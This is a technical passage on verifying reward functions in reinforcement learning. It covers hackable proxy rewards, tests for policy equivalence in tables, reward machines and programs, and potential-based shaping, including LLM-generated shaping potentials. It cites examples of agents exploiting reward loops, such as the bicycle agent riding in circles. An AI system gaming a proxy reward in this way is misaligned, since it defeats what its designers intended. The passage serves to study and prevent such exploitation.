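This difference between fixed and random choices is general. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all visit the same states and actions equally often, there is a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward. The deterministic policies of a finite MDP form such a set. But considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because the main theorem still applies to them.

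The three-action example shows why. One policy takes b with probability 95% and c with 5%, while another takes b with 90% and a with 10%.

| | a pays 1 | a pays −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% b, 5% c | 1.026 | 1.026 |
| 90% b, 10% a | 1.072 | 0.472 |

Both rewards have the same single best action, but they disagree about two policies that choose it at least 90% of the time.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if the only problem is a complicated behaviour that training is unlikely to find, one with a low proxy reward and a high true reward. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Proving that a pair is unhackable is therefore a strong guarantee, but finding that it is hackable is only weak evidence that training will go wrong.

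### Comparing two tables

For tabular rewards in a finite MDP, an algorithm can decide all three kinds of agreement. To check whether two rewards are equal, it only has to compare their entries for every transition that can occur.

To compare optimal policies, the algorithm solves the MDP once for each reward. Let r(s, a) be the average reward for taking action a in state s, that is, the sum of p(s′ | s, a) · r(s, a, s′) over the next states s′. The algorithm then solves a linear program with one unknown v(s) per state:

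minimise Σ v(s), subject to v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every s and a.

The solution is the optimal value function V\*, which gives the highest expected return from each state. V\* satisfies the constraints because, by the Bellman equation, V\*(s) equals the largest of the right-hand sides for s. If v also satisfies the constraints, then v(s) is at least any policy's expected reward in one step plus γ times the expected value of v at the next state. Applying this inequality n times shows that v(s) is at least the policy's expected discounted reward over n steps plus a remainder that shrinks like γⁿ. So v(s) is at least the expected return of every policy from s, and therefore at least V\*(s).

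An action is optimal in a state exactly when its constraint holds with equality. The two rewards are policy-equivalent if they make the same actions optimal in every reachable state. In the example, the original payments give the starting state a value of 1.08, and only b's constraint holds with equality. With payments of 2 and 2.1, the value is 2 and only a's constraint holds with equality, so the edit changed the optimal policy.

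If the rewards, the probabilities and γ are all rational, so is V\*, and linear programming can find it exactly in polynomial time. The arithmetic must be exact because the test checks for equalities. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly larger than 0.3, so a solver might find one optimal action where there are two.

Skalse and colleagues also describe every reward that has the same optimal policies as R₁. A reward R₂ does so exactly when some function ψ of states satisfies

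r₂(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) ψ(s′) ≤ ψ(s) for every s and a,

with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁. They call such a change an optimality-preserving transformation.

The proof uses the fact that every state has at least one optimal action under R₁, so the largest left-hand side for each state equals ψ(s). That is the Bellman equation for R₂, which has only one solution, so ψ is the optimal value function of R₂. The actions that give equality are therefore the optimal ones under R₂ as well as under R₁. Conversely, if the two rewards have the same optimal actions, the optimal value function of R₂ satisfies the conditions on ψ.

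This test is no faster than solving both MDPs, but it shows how much policy-equivalent rewards can differ. A designer can choose any ψ, set the rewards of the optimal actions so that equality holds, and give every other action any lower reward. Changing a's reward from 1 to −5 and potential-based shaping are both examples.

The 2023 paper left the ranking of all policies to future work. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when a combination of three changes turns one into the other. The changes are multiplying by a positive constant, potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing its average. In symbols, there must be a number k > 0 and a function Φ of states such that

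r₂(s, a) = k · r₁(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for every s and a.

These equations are linear in k and one unknown per state, so a linear program that maximises k can determine whether they have a solution with positive k.

The edit that lowers a's reward to −5 changes the ranking of policies. After the episode ends, the agent stays in an end state where it earns 0, so Φ(end) = γΦ(end) and therefore Φ(end) = 0. Action c leads to the end state and earns 0 under both reward functions, so Φ(start) = 0 too. The equation for action a is then −5 = k, which no positive k satisfies.

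We can use the same equations to decide whether two rewards are hackable in a finite MDP. The equations have a solution with k = 0 exactly when R₂ is trivial, and swapping the two rewards gives the same test for R₁. The pair is hackable exactly when neither reward is trivial and the equations have no solution with k > 0.

### Changing the environment or the discount factor

Two reward functions that are policy-equivalent in one environment may not be in another. Suppose an edit raises b's delayed reward from 1.2 to 2 and leaves a's reward at 1. At γ = 0.9, b is the best action before and after the edit. At γ = 0.8, b is worth 0.96 before the edit and 1.6 after, so the best action changes from a to b.

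Different transition probabilities can also break the equivalence. Suppose that an action leads to either of two next states with probability 1/2. One reward gives 0 for both states, and another gives 10 for the first and −10 for the second. Both average 0, so they rank all policies identically. If the first state's probability is actually 0.6, the second reward averages 2 while the first still averages 0.

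Skalse and colleagues prove that the error has no limit. For any reward in a training environment, moving reward between next states can leave every state–action pair's average reward there unchanged. In another environment, the same change can give any average rewards to the pairs whose transition probabilities differ. A reviewer who compares rankings in a simulator therefore learns little about the real system wherever the simulator's probabilities are slightly off. This problem doesn't arise if the two rewards are equal on every transition that can occur in the real environment.

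### Comparing two reward machines

One can compare two reward machines by running them side by side on the same labels. Each state of the joint machine is a pair ⟨u, v⟩, with u from the first machine and v from the second, and the joint machine outputs both rewards at each step. Its product with the environment has at most |S| × |U₁| × |U₂| states. The two machines give the same rewards in this environment exactly when both output the same reward on every possible move from a reachable state of that product.

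The comparison depends on the environment because the environment rules out some label sequences. For example, suppose somebody adds a third state, u₂, to the key-and-door machine. The machine enters u₂ when the robot opens the door. From u₂, the label "key" leads to u₁, and any other label leads back to u₀. These transitions all give a reward of 0, except that a typo makes "door" give 5.

On the sequence "key, door, door", the old machine outputs 0, 1, 0 and the new one outputs 0, 1, 5. But if the environment produces "door" only when the robot enters the right cell, the label can't occur twice in a row. The search of the joint product finds five reachable states out of a possible 18:

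⟨middle, u₀, u₀⟩, ⟨left, u₁, u₁⟩, ⟨door, u₀, u₀⟩, ⟨middle, u₁, u₁⟩ and ⟨door, u₀, u₂⟩.

The two outputs agree on every move from these states, so the typo is harmless in this corridor. The typo would matter if somebody changed the labelling function to output "door" whenever the robot is in that cell.

Xu and colleagues work out how long a test has to be to expose a difference. If two machines give different rewards on some label sequence that the environment can produce, they differ on one of length at most

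2^|S| · (|U₁| + |U₂| + 2) − 1.

The proof converts each machine into a finite automaton that accepts its correct sequences of label–reward pairs, which takes one extra state. It also converts the environment into an automaton that accepts the label sequences the environment can produce, which may need up to 2^|S| states. The bound then follows from a standard theorem that if two automata with m and n states differ, they differ on some input of length at most m + n − 1.

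In the corridor, with machines of two and three states, Xu and colleagues' bound is 55. The joint product gives a bound of 18, because the shortest route to a difference never visits the same joint state twice. The joint product's bound is also far lower for larger environments. An office task in the same paper has a 9 × 12 grid, so 2^|S| is about 3 × 10³², but the joint product of two five-state machines has at most 2,700 states. Xu and colleagues' bound is lower only when the machines are large and the environment is tiny.

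They need the bound for an algorithm that learns a reward machine and a policy together. The algorithm provably reaches an optimal policy if each episode is long enough to reveal any mistake in the learned machine. For the office grid, that would take more than 10³³ steps per episode. In their experiments, which used some optimisations to speed up the algorithm, episodes of 1,000 steps were enough.

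To compare optimal policies, an algorithm solves the joint product twice, once for each machine's rewards, and compares the optimal actions in every reachable state. Suppose that a second version of the key-and-door machine pays 1 for picking up the key and nothing for opening the door. The machines' states change in the same way, so the joint product has only four reachable states. At γ = 0.9, the solutions are:

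| State | Best action under both | Value if the door pays | Value if the key pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨middle, no key⟩ | left | 2.36 | 2.91 |
| ⟨left, key⟩ | right | 2.62 | 2.12 |
| ⟨middle, key⟩ | right | 2.91 | 2.36 |
| ⟨door, no key⟩ | left | 2.12 | 2.62 |

The two rewards are policy-equivalent, although the new one is given for picking up keys and the old one for opening doors. The robot has to open the door before it can pick up another key, so the best way to collect keys is also the best way to open doors. But the two rewards rank some policies differently. A robot that picks up the key and then stays in the left cell forever gets 1 under the new reward and 0 under the old one, while a robot that always moves right gets 0 under both.

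### Recovering a reward machine from behaviour

Some researchers start from a policy and try to work out which reward machine produced it. Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour after every label history, but they define an optimal policy differently, as one that maximises return plus a bonus for acting randomly. Exactly one policy does this, and it gives every action a nonzero probability.

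That makes their equivalence stricter than having the same set of ordinary optimal policies. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between rewards of 1 and 0, and the bonus has a weight of 1. It picks the better option with probability 0.73. Doubling both rewards raises that probability to 0.88 but doesn't change the ranking of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same policy of this kind exactly when they differ by potential-based shaping and by moving reward between next states, which means k must equal 1 in the ranking equations.

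The algorithm of Shehab and colleagues takes as input the environment, its labels, and the agent's action probabilities for every label history up to a certain length. If two histories lead to different behaviour in the same environment state, the machine must be in different states after them. A logical constraint solver finds the smallest machine that fits these facts, and a further step fills in the rewards. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S| × u² are enough to recover a machine equivalent to the true one, where u is the largest number of states the machine may have. The proof again uses a joint product, this time of the true and learned machines.

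In practice, much shorter histories are often enough. For the patrol task with 16 cells and a four-state machine, the formula gives a length of 256, but histories of length 6 left only six solutions, all of them the true machine with its states renamed.

A task with coloured blocks was more ambiguous. The robot has to stack the blocks in one configuration and then another without passing through a forbidden one. In the true machine, success leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever, and passing through the forbidden configuration leads to a state that gives 0 forever. The robot's actions no longer affect its reward in either state, so it behaves randomly in both, and its behaviour doesn't show which one it is in. With histories of length 8 and up to four machine states, more than 1,000 machine structures fit the data.

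In a follow-up paper, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) show that histories of length |S| × u² are still long enough when the algorithm doesn't know the labels either. In two tasks on a 4 × 4 grid, they recovered the true machine and labels, apart from the choice of names. The number of histories grows exponentially with length, so they also developed a method that asks only about those most likely to rule out many candidates. For the patrol task, this reduced the number of pairs of conflicting histories from 414 million to 292,000.

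Shehab and colleagues' algorithm stops when the remaining candidates differ only in their names. They point out that it could stop earlier, once all the candidates are policy-equivalent, but leave a test for this to future work. For candidates whose rewards are already filled in, one could test this by solving the ranking equations on the joint product with k = 1.

### Comparing two reward programs

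If two reward programs always halt and have finitely many inputs, a checker can turn them into tables and use the methods above. With infinitely many inputs, none of the three kinds of agreement is decidable, and the endless corridor needs only one pair of programs to show it. Let R₁ be 0 everywhere. Let R₂ pay 1 for "go" in cell n if M halts at exactly step n, and 0 otherwise:

```
def R2(n, action):
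    if action != "go":
        return 0
    return halted_by(n) - halted_by(n - 1)
```

Here `halted_by` is the step-limited halting test, and M takes at least one step.

If M never halts, R₂ is 0 everywhere too, so the two rewards are equal and every policy is optimal under both. If M halts at step k, the rewards differ only on the move out of cell k. An agent that stops in cell 0 is still optimal under R₁, but under R₂ it misses a return of γᵏ. So R₁ and R₂ are policy-equivalent if and only if M never halts. The same condition determines whether the rewards are equal and whether they rank policies the same way. No algorithm can even confirm any of these three properties in every case where it holds, because it could then confirm that M runs forever whenever M does.

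The construction needs a small change to cover hackability, because R₁ is trivial and a trivial reward can't be part of a hackable pair. Both programs now also give a reward of 1 for "stop" in cell 0, and R₁ serves as the true reward. If M halts at step k, walking forever earns 0 under R₁ and γᵏ under R₂. A policy that stops in cell 0 with a small probability ε, and otherwise stops in cell 1, earns ε under both rewards. When 0 < ε < γᵏ, the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. If M never halts, the rewards are equal and the pair is unhackable.

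For always-halting programs, a search can refute a false claim that two rewards are equal by finding one input on which their outputs differ. Equality is Π1-complete for these programs, because Matos proved this for the special case of comparing a program with `return 0`.

If the programs may hang, deciding whether two of them compute the same function is Π2-complete. To prove this, Matos takes any program f and writes a program g that runs f on its input and then outputs 0. This g computes the same function as `return 0` exactly when f halts on every input, and deciding whether a program halts on every input is a standard Π2-complete problem.

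For programs that always halt, policy equivalence is harder to check than equality. Finding an input where two programs give different rewards doesn't refute policy equivalence, since the optimal policies may still be the same. No search can refute every false claim of policy equivalence, as a second pair of programs shows. Let γ = 0.9, and let R₃ give 1 for "stop" in cell 0 and 0 for "stop" in any other cell. For "go" in cell n, R₃ gives ½ × (5/9)ⁿ if M hasn't halted within n steps, and 0 if it has. After discounting, the nonzero rewards for "go" are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. R₄ is the same as R₃ except that it gives 2 for "stop" in cell 0.

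- If M never halts, walking forever earns exactly 1 under R₃, the same as stopping at once, so both actions are optimal in cell 0. Under R₄, only stopping is optimal.
- If M halts at step k, walking forever earns only 1 − 2⁻ᵏ under R₃. Stopping is then the only optimal action in cell 0 under both rewards. The rewards are the same in all later cells, so the optimal actions there are too.

R₃ and R₄ are therefore policy-equivalent exactly when M halts. An algorithm that could detect every failure of policy equivalence would detect that M runs forever. The two reductions together show that policy equivalence is in neither Σ1 nor Π1, but they don't determine its exact level.

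### Approximate comparisons

Both reductions depend on differences that may be extremely small. If M halts at step 1,000, an agent in cell 0 can earn an extra return of 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶, under R₂. A reviewer who can ignore such differences can use a simple test if the discount factor is below 1 and both rewards stay between −B and B, which clipping can guarantee.

Suppose that two rewards agree on every transition the agent can make in its first T steps. From then on they differ by at most 2B per step, so the expected returns of any policy differ by at most

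2B · γᵀ / (1 − γ).

With B = 1, γ = 0.9 and T = 100, the bound is about 0.0005. In the endless corridor, a checker only has to compare the two programs on 200 inputs, the two actions in each of the first 100 cells. If the programs agree on all of them, a policy that is optimal for one reward falls short of the best return under the other by at most twice the bound, or about 0.001. This holds for an agent that starts in cell 0, but not for one that starts in cell 500.

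The test takes little computation in the corridor because the agent can reach only one new cell per step. It is impractical for a reward that reads the whole history, because the number of histories grows exponentially with T.

Teams can also restrict how people edit an approved reward. For example, they can require that the new program only call the old one and multiply the result by a positive constant. The ranking of policies then stays the same in every environment, and a parser can check the rule from the program's text, so nobody has to analyse what the old program computes.

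## Checking whether one reward is a potential-based shaping of another

Like multiplying by a positive constant, potential-based shaping keeps the ranking of policies the same in every environment. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state, usually a higher one closer to the goal. The new reward is

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A reviewer has to check whether the difference between two rewards, D = R₂ − R₁, is a shaping term. It is one if D(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state.

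The subtraction stops an agent from collecting bonuses by repeating a loop. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of four states leading to a goal, with no discounting. Each move between these states earns −1, and the final move to the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, one step forward and one step back earn 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat them forever. If the potential instead rises by 3 from each state to the next, the step back loses an extra 3, and the two steps earn 2 − 4 = −2, as they did without the bonus.

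### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a shaping term to a reward preserves the optimal policies, and that no other added term is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment. *Robusta* (2021) restates the second result as follows. If the added term D is not a shaping term, then for some transition probabilities and some original reward, no policy that is optimal after adding D was optimal before.

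To prove the first half, follow a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for T steps. The discounted sum of the shaping terms is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})).

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens all the way along. Only the two ends are left:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

With finitely many states, Φ is bounded, so for γ below 1 the first term shrinks to 0 as T grows. Shaping therefore adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to the return of every infinite run from s₀. Every policy's expected return changes by that amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The argument does not depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment.

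The second half has a short proof when each action has only one possible next state. Suppose that adding D never changes the optimal policies, whatever the original reward is. Let the original reward be 0 everywhere, so that every policy is optimal. Every policy must then be optimal under D as well, which means that all policies earn the same return V(s) from each state s. An agent that first moves from s to s′ gets

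V(s) = D(s, a, s′) + γV(s′),

and with Φ = −V this equation becomes D(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If an action can lead to several next states, the same argument determines only the average of D over them. That is why the theorem considers terms that have to work for all transition probabilities. Ng and colleagues' proof assumes that any state might lead to any other, but designers usually know more than that. A robot on a grid can't teleport, for example, even if nobody knows where the walls are. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, proved that shaping terms are still the only safe additions given such knowledge, provided that whenever a state has two possible next states, two different actions could lead to them. (They assume bounded rewards and potentials.)

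A reward that fails the shaping test may still have the same optimal policies as the original. The theorem covers additions that are safe for every reward, but the optimality-preserving transformations in the previous section allow many more for one particular reward in one environment.

### Tables

For two tabular rewards, the question is a system of linear equations. There is one unknown Φ(s) for each state and one equation for each possible transition:

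γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = D(s, a, s′).

Standard linear algebra solves this in polynomial time, but for γ below 1 there is an even simpler method. If the agent can stay in state s, the equation for that self-transition contains only one unknown, so

Φ(s) = −D(s, a, s)/(1 − γ).

Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, with γ = 0.9. The agent can move from A to B and from B to C, and it can stay in B or C.

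| Transition | D | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B to B | −1 | Φ(B) = 1/0.1 = 10 |
| C to C | −2 | Φ(C) = 2/0.1 = 20 |
| A to B | 9 | Φ(A) = 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| B to C | 8 | check: 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 |

The first three rows determine the potentials, and the fourth is consistent with them, so D is a shaping term. If D were 9 for the move from B to C, the check would fail and D would not be a shaping term, because no other potentials satisfy the first three rows.

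This change of 1 affects behaviour. Let the original reward be 0 everywhere, so an agent in B has no reason to prefer staying or leaving. Under D, staying in B forever earns −1/0.1 = −10. With the correct value of 8, moving to C and staying there also earns 8 − 0.9 × 20 = −10. With 9, it earns −9, so leaving at once becomes the only optimal choice.

A state without a self-transition still leads to a loop, because an agent that keeps moving through a finite table must eventually go round one. If a loop starting from s has L moves and the discounted sum of D around it is S, then Φ(s) = −S/(1 − γᴸ). For example, if the agent could only move back and forth between B and C, with D equal to 8 from B to C and −11 from C to B, the sum from B would be 8 − 0.9 × 11 = −1.9, so Φ(B) = 1.9/0.19 = 10, as before. The checker can then work backwards from the loops to every other state and test the remaining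 transitions.

The checker should ignore transitions that the agent can never make, because the value of D on one of them could make the test fail without affecting any possible run. Skalse and colleagues prove that if D adds the same amount to every possible run from the start, D is a shaping term on every transition the agent can reach.

Terminal states need a potential of 0, like the end state in the three-action example. In an example from University of Kent slides, an agent in a state with potential 0 chooses between a goal with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and a goal with no reward and a potential of 1,000. At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 109 and 900, so the agent picks the goal with no reward. If the task continued, later steps would cancel the 900, but the episode ends at the goal.

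The answer also depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the self-transitions in the example give Φ(B) = 100 and Φ(C) = 200, so the move from B to C would have to earn 98 instead of 8. Hints that are safe at one discount factor may therefore mislead an agent that uses another.

If every entry of D is within ε of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), each policy's return is within ε/(1 − γ) of its return under exact shaping. A policy that is optimal under one reward then falls short of the best return under the other by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is negligible for rounding errors.

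Without discounting (γ = 1), the equations become Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = D(s, a, s′). A self-transition no longer determines the potential, but its entry in D must be 0. Adding the same constant to every potential doesn't affect these equations, so the checker can set Φ = 0 in the starting state and search outwards. It assigns each newly found state the sum of D along the route to it, then tests the transitions it didn't use. The test succeeds exactly when all routes from the start to the same state have the same sum.

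With potentials of 0, 10 and 20 on A, B and C, D would be 10 for each move forward and 0 for staying. If the second 10 were changed to 11, D would still pass the test here, with Φ(C) raised to 21, because there is no second route to C that would require a different value.

In particular, D must sum to 0 around every loop. The bicycle bonus fails because a step forward and a step back add up to 3. Slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem with a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball, since those rewards can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

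Without discounting, whether shaping preserves the optimal policies also depends on how runs end. Klassen gives the usual condition that every policy reaches a final state with probability 1 and earns nothing afterwards. Shaping then adds Φ(end) − Φ(start) to every run's return, so all final states must have the same potential.

### Reward machines

For reward machines, the equations use the states of the product MDP. To compare two machines, a checker builds the joint product from the previous section, computes D on each move from a reachable state, and solves for one potential per product state.

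In the key-and-door task, we saw that rewarding the key instead of the door leaves the optimal policies unchanged. But the new reward is not a potential-based shaping of the old one. The robot can stay in the left cell with the key, or at the door without it, and D = 0 for both, so both states have a potential of 0. Walking from the left cell to the middle with the key also has D = 0, so being in the middle with the key has a potential of 0 too. Opening the door should then have D = 0, but it has D = −1.

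A designer who wants to encourage the robot to pick up the key can use a potential of 1 while it has the key and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.9, the rewards are:

| Move | Old reward | Shaping term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Any move that keeps the key | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Open the door | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Any other move | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the new reward, going left, right, right earns 0.9 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.81, the same as opening the door on the third step earned before. A robot that picks up the key and keeps it forever earns 0.9 and then loses 0.1 per step, for a discounted total of 0.

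This potential depends on the machine state. Moving from the middle to the left cell earns 0.9 without the key and −0.1 with it, and no potential defined on the cell alone can give both values. So the same change can be a shaping term on the product state space but fail the test on the environment's states. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that a potential on machine states is ordinary shaping on a larger state space, and that the usual theorem covers it.

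Toro Icarte and colleagues compute such potentials automatically. They treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose the labels, find the best return v\*(u) from each machine state, and set Φ(u) = −v\*(u). For the coffee task at γ = 0.9, this gives −0.9 before the robot has the coffee, −1 afterwards and 0 at the end. With these potentials, waiting gives a reward of 0.09 per step without coffee and 0.1 with it, and stepping on a decoration, which ends the episode in failure, gives 0.9 or 1 respectively. The discounted total is 0.9 either way, since waiting forever from the start gives 0.09/0.1 = 0.9 and breaking a decoration on the first step gives 0.9 immediately.

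In their experiments, these hints helped ordinary Q-learning on grid worlds but didn't help in continuous environments. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) adapts the method to agents that can't be sure which machine state they are in by averaging the potentials of the machine states, weighted by how likely each state is.

### Reward programs

For programs with infinitely many inputs, the question is undecidable even if every program halts. Take the endless corridor and any always-halting reward program R₁, and let R₂ be R₁ plus this term:

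```
def D(n, action, next_n):
    return halted_by(n) if action == "go" else 0
```

Here `halted_by` is again the step-limited halting test for M. If M never halts, D is 0 everywhere, which is a shaping term with Φ = 0. If M halts after k steps, then from cell k onwards D is 1 for "go" and 0 for "stop", even when `n` and `next_n` are the same. γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, so no Φ can produce both values. So D is a shaping term if and only if M never halts.

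This version of the argument compares the two actions on transitions that can't all occur, since "stop" never leads to the next cell. The question is still undecidable when restricted to possible transitions. Stopping in cell n leads to the end state, which has a potential of 0, and D is 0 for that move, so Φ(n) must be 0 for every n. D must then also be 0 for every "go", which again is true only if M never halts.

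To find the exact level, suppose that the programs always halt and return a number for every triple of state, action and next state, including self-transitions. Choose any action a₀. For γ below 1, the only possible potential is

Φ(s) = −D(s, a₀, s)/(1 − γ),

which a checker can compute by running both reward programs once. (For γ = 1, it can choose a reference state s₀ and use Φ(s) = D(s₀, a₀, s).) D is a shaping term exactly when every transition satisfies D(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and a checker can test any one transition with three values of D. So the question has the Π1 pattern, "every input passes a test".

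Checking whether one reward is a potential-based shaping of another is also as hard as any Π1 question. A claim of the form "every n passes this test" is true exactly when a program that searches for a failing n runs forever, and the reduction above turns any such program into a reward. The problem is therefore Π1-complete.

This makes shaping easier to refute than policy equivalence, because checking transitions one by one will eventually disprove any false claim of shaping.

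Leaving out self-transitions can make the test meaningless. Suppose the corridor has only the action "go". Then every D is a shaping term, because we can set Φ(0) = 0 and compute the rest in order with Φ(n + 1) = (D(n) + Φ(n))/γ. Jenner and colleagues give a similar example on the integers, where an agent moves away from 0 in either direction. Any reward there has the form of a shaping term, including one that makes left better than right. The potentials can grow without limit, and the telescoping proof then fails.

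### Unbounded potentials

The endless corridor with both actions shows how an unbounded potential can change the optimal policies. Let R = 0 everywhere, so that every policy is optimal, and let Φ(n) = γ^(−n), with a potential of 0 at the end state. The shaping terms are

- for "go" in cell n: γ · γ^(−(n+1)) − γ^(−n) = 0
- for "stop" in cell n: γ · 0 − γ^(−n) = −γ^(−n).

An agent that stops in cell n gets −γ^(−n) after n steps, which discounts to −1. An agent that walks forever gets 0. Walking forever is now the only optimal behaviour, although the added term has the potential-based form on every transition. The change can also reverse a strict preference. If the original reward is 0.5 for stopping in cell 0 and 0 otherwise, stopping at once is best before the change. After the change, stopping at once earns −0.5 and walking forever is best.

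After T steps of walking, the shaping terms telescope to γᵀΦ(T) − Φ(0) = 1 − 1 = 0. The first term stays at 1 instead of shrinking to 0, so shaping doesn't change the return from walking forever, though it is supposed to change every run's return by −Φ(0). The proof requires γᵗΦ(s_t) to approach 0 as t grows. A bounded potential guarantees this, but some unbounded ones also work. With Φ(n) = n in the corridor, an agent can't get beyond cell t in t steps, and γᵗt approaches 0.

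Bahrpeyma lists boundedness of the potential as a condition for endless runs, separate from Ng and colleagues' theorem. *Distribution Guided Active Feature Acquisition* (2024) includes this condition in its statement of the theorem for infinite state spaces. That paper trains an agent to decide which facts to collect before classifying an item, and its potential is minus the remaining uncertainty about the class, measured as entropy. For a fixed number of classes, entropy is at most the logarithm of that number, so the potential is bounded.

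Arbitrary code offers no such guarantee. Without it, no algorithm can decide whether shaping preserves the optimal policies, even when we know that the reward has the shaping form and have the code for Φ. A small change to the counterexample shows this. Let R = 0 again, and let Φ(n) be γ^(−n) if M has halted within n steps, and 0 otherwise. M takes at least one step, so Φ(0) = 0. If M never halts, the shaping term is 0 and the optimal policies stay the same. If M halts, an agent that walks forever gains 1 in total, while one that stops anywhere gains 0, so stopping is no longer optimal.

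Deciding whether the potential Φ is bounded is Σ2-complete, as it is for rewards. The hardness proof uses the counting program g from Matos's proof as the potential. The difference D = γg(n′) − g(n) is then a shaping term, and g is the only potential that fits it on all transitions, including self-transitions. D therefore has a bounded potential exactly when g is bounded. The problem is in Σ2 because a difference is a shaping term with a bounded potential exactly when there is some B such that every transition passes the shaping test and every state's potential is between −B and B.

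If D lies between −B and B and includes self-transitions, the formula for Φ gives a bound of B/(1 − γ). Jenner and colleagues need a self-transition only in the starting state. They prove that if the sum of D along a route depends only on the route's two ends and its length, the potential is bounded when D is bounded and the agent can reach every state within some fixed number of steps. The endless corridor does not meet that last condition.

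### Computing the shaping term in the training code

A designer can avoid the undecidable question by writing only the potential and letting the training code work out the difference:

```
def clipped_phi(s):
    return 0 if terminal(s) else max(-B, min(B, phi(s)))

def shaped(s, a, s2):
    return R(s, a, s2) + gamma * clipped_phi(s2) - clipped_phi(s)
```

This template guarantees the shaping form for any `phi` that always returns a number and uses only the state. A parser can check that a program follows the template. The clip secures the bound, but it must be applied to the potential, because clipping the shaping term itself, as in the wrapper for bounded rewards, can destroy the form. In the example with A, B and C, limiting D to between −5 and 5 would turn the 9 and the 8 into 5, and the check would fail.

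Several recent systems use this construction with potentials that nobody wrote by hand. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a model that interprets images supplies the potential. The theorem doesn't require the potential to be accurate, so the model's mistakes can slow learning but can't change which policies are optimal. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) uses a potential expressed as symbolic code for robot manipulation and adds a second that rises with each completed milestone.

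Most generated reward code is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that Eureka and Text2Reward generate general reward functions, so a bad output can change the optimal policy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about its own generated rewards. Even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone may change which route is best.

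*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* asks a language model for a score between 0 and 1 and clips anything outside that range. A language model may also give the same state two different scores. Suppose a state scores 0.6 when the agent arrives and 0.5 when the code asks again as the agent leaves. The two no longer cancel, and the agent keeps an extra 0.1, discounted to that step. Storing the first score and reusing it fixes this. Potentials may even change during training, as Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012, if the code uses

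γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s),

where Φₖ is the version in use at step k. Each version's value then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Bahrpeyma warns that the proof doesn't cover training code that stores old transitions and later recomputes only one of the two potentials.

When episodes have a time limit, potential-based shaping can slightly change the difference between two policies' returns. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) train agents to cross small grids in at most 324 steps with γ = 0.99. When time runs out, the agent is in an ordinary state with a nonzero potential, so the term γ³²⁴Φ(s) remains in the shaped return. Since γ³²⁴ is about 0.04, the difference between two policies' returns can change by at most 0.08 times the largest absolute potential.

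The experiments also show how much the choice of potential affects learning. On grids with a strip of lava broken by one gap, agents learned faster with a potential based on the shortest path to the goal than with no shaping. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit and more than doubled the deaths in lava early in training. Both potentials are negative until the episode ends and then jump to 0, so falling into lava gives a positive shaping reward. Halfway along, the straight-line potential gives about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. The discounted total of the shaping rewards is the same whether a run ends in lava or at the goal, but an agent that has barely started learning responds to the immediate reward.

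Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested a bonus that rewards progress but doesn't penalize moving away, the same design as in the bicycle experiment. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells forever is worth about 2.0 under this bonus with straight-line distances, while reaching the goal is worth less than 1. None of the 20 agents trained with the bonus learned the task.

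## Checking whether a reward depends only on the observed state

The shaping template works only if the potential depends on the state alone, so a language model that scores the same state differently on two occasions breaks this condition. A reviewer may also worry that a whole reward function depends on something other than the state.

Write the input of a reward program as a pair (o, h). Here o is what the agent observes, and h is everything else the code can read, such as simulator internals, the clock, earlier steps or a log file. (For a reward on transitions, o includes the action and the observations before and after it.) The reward depends only on the observed state if

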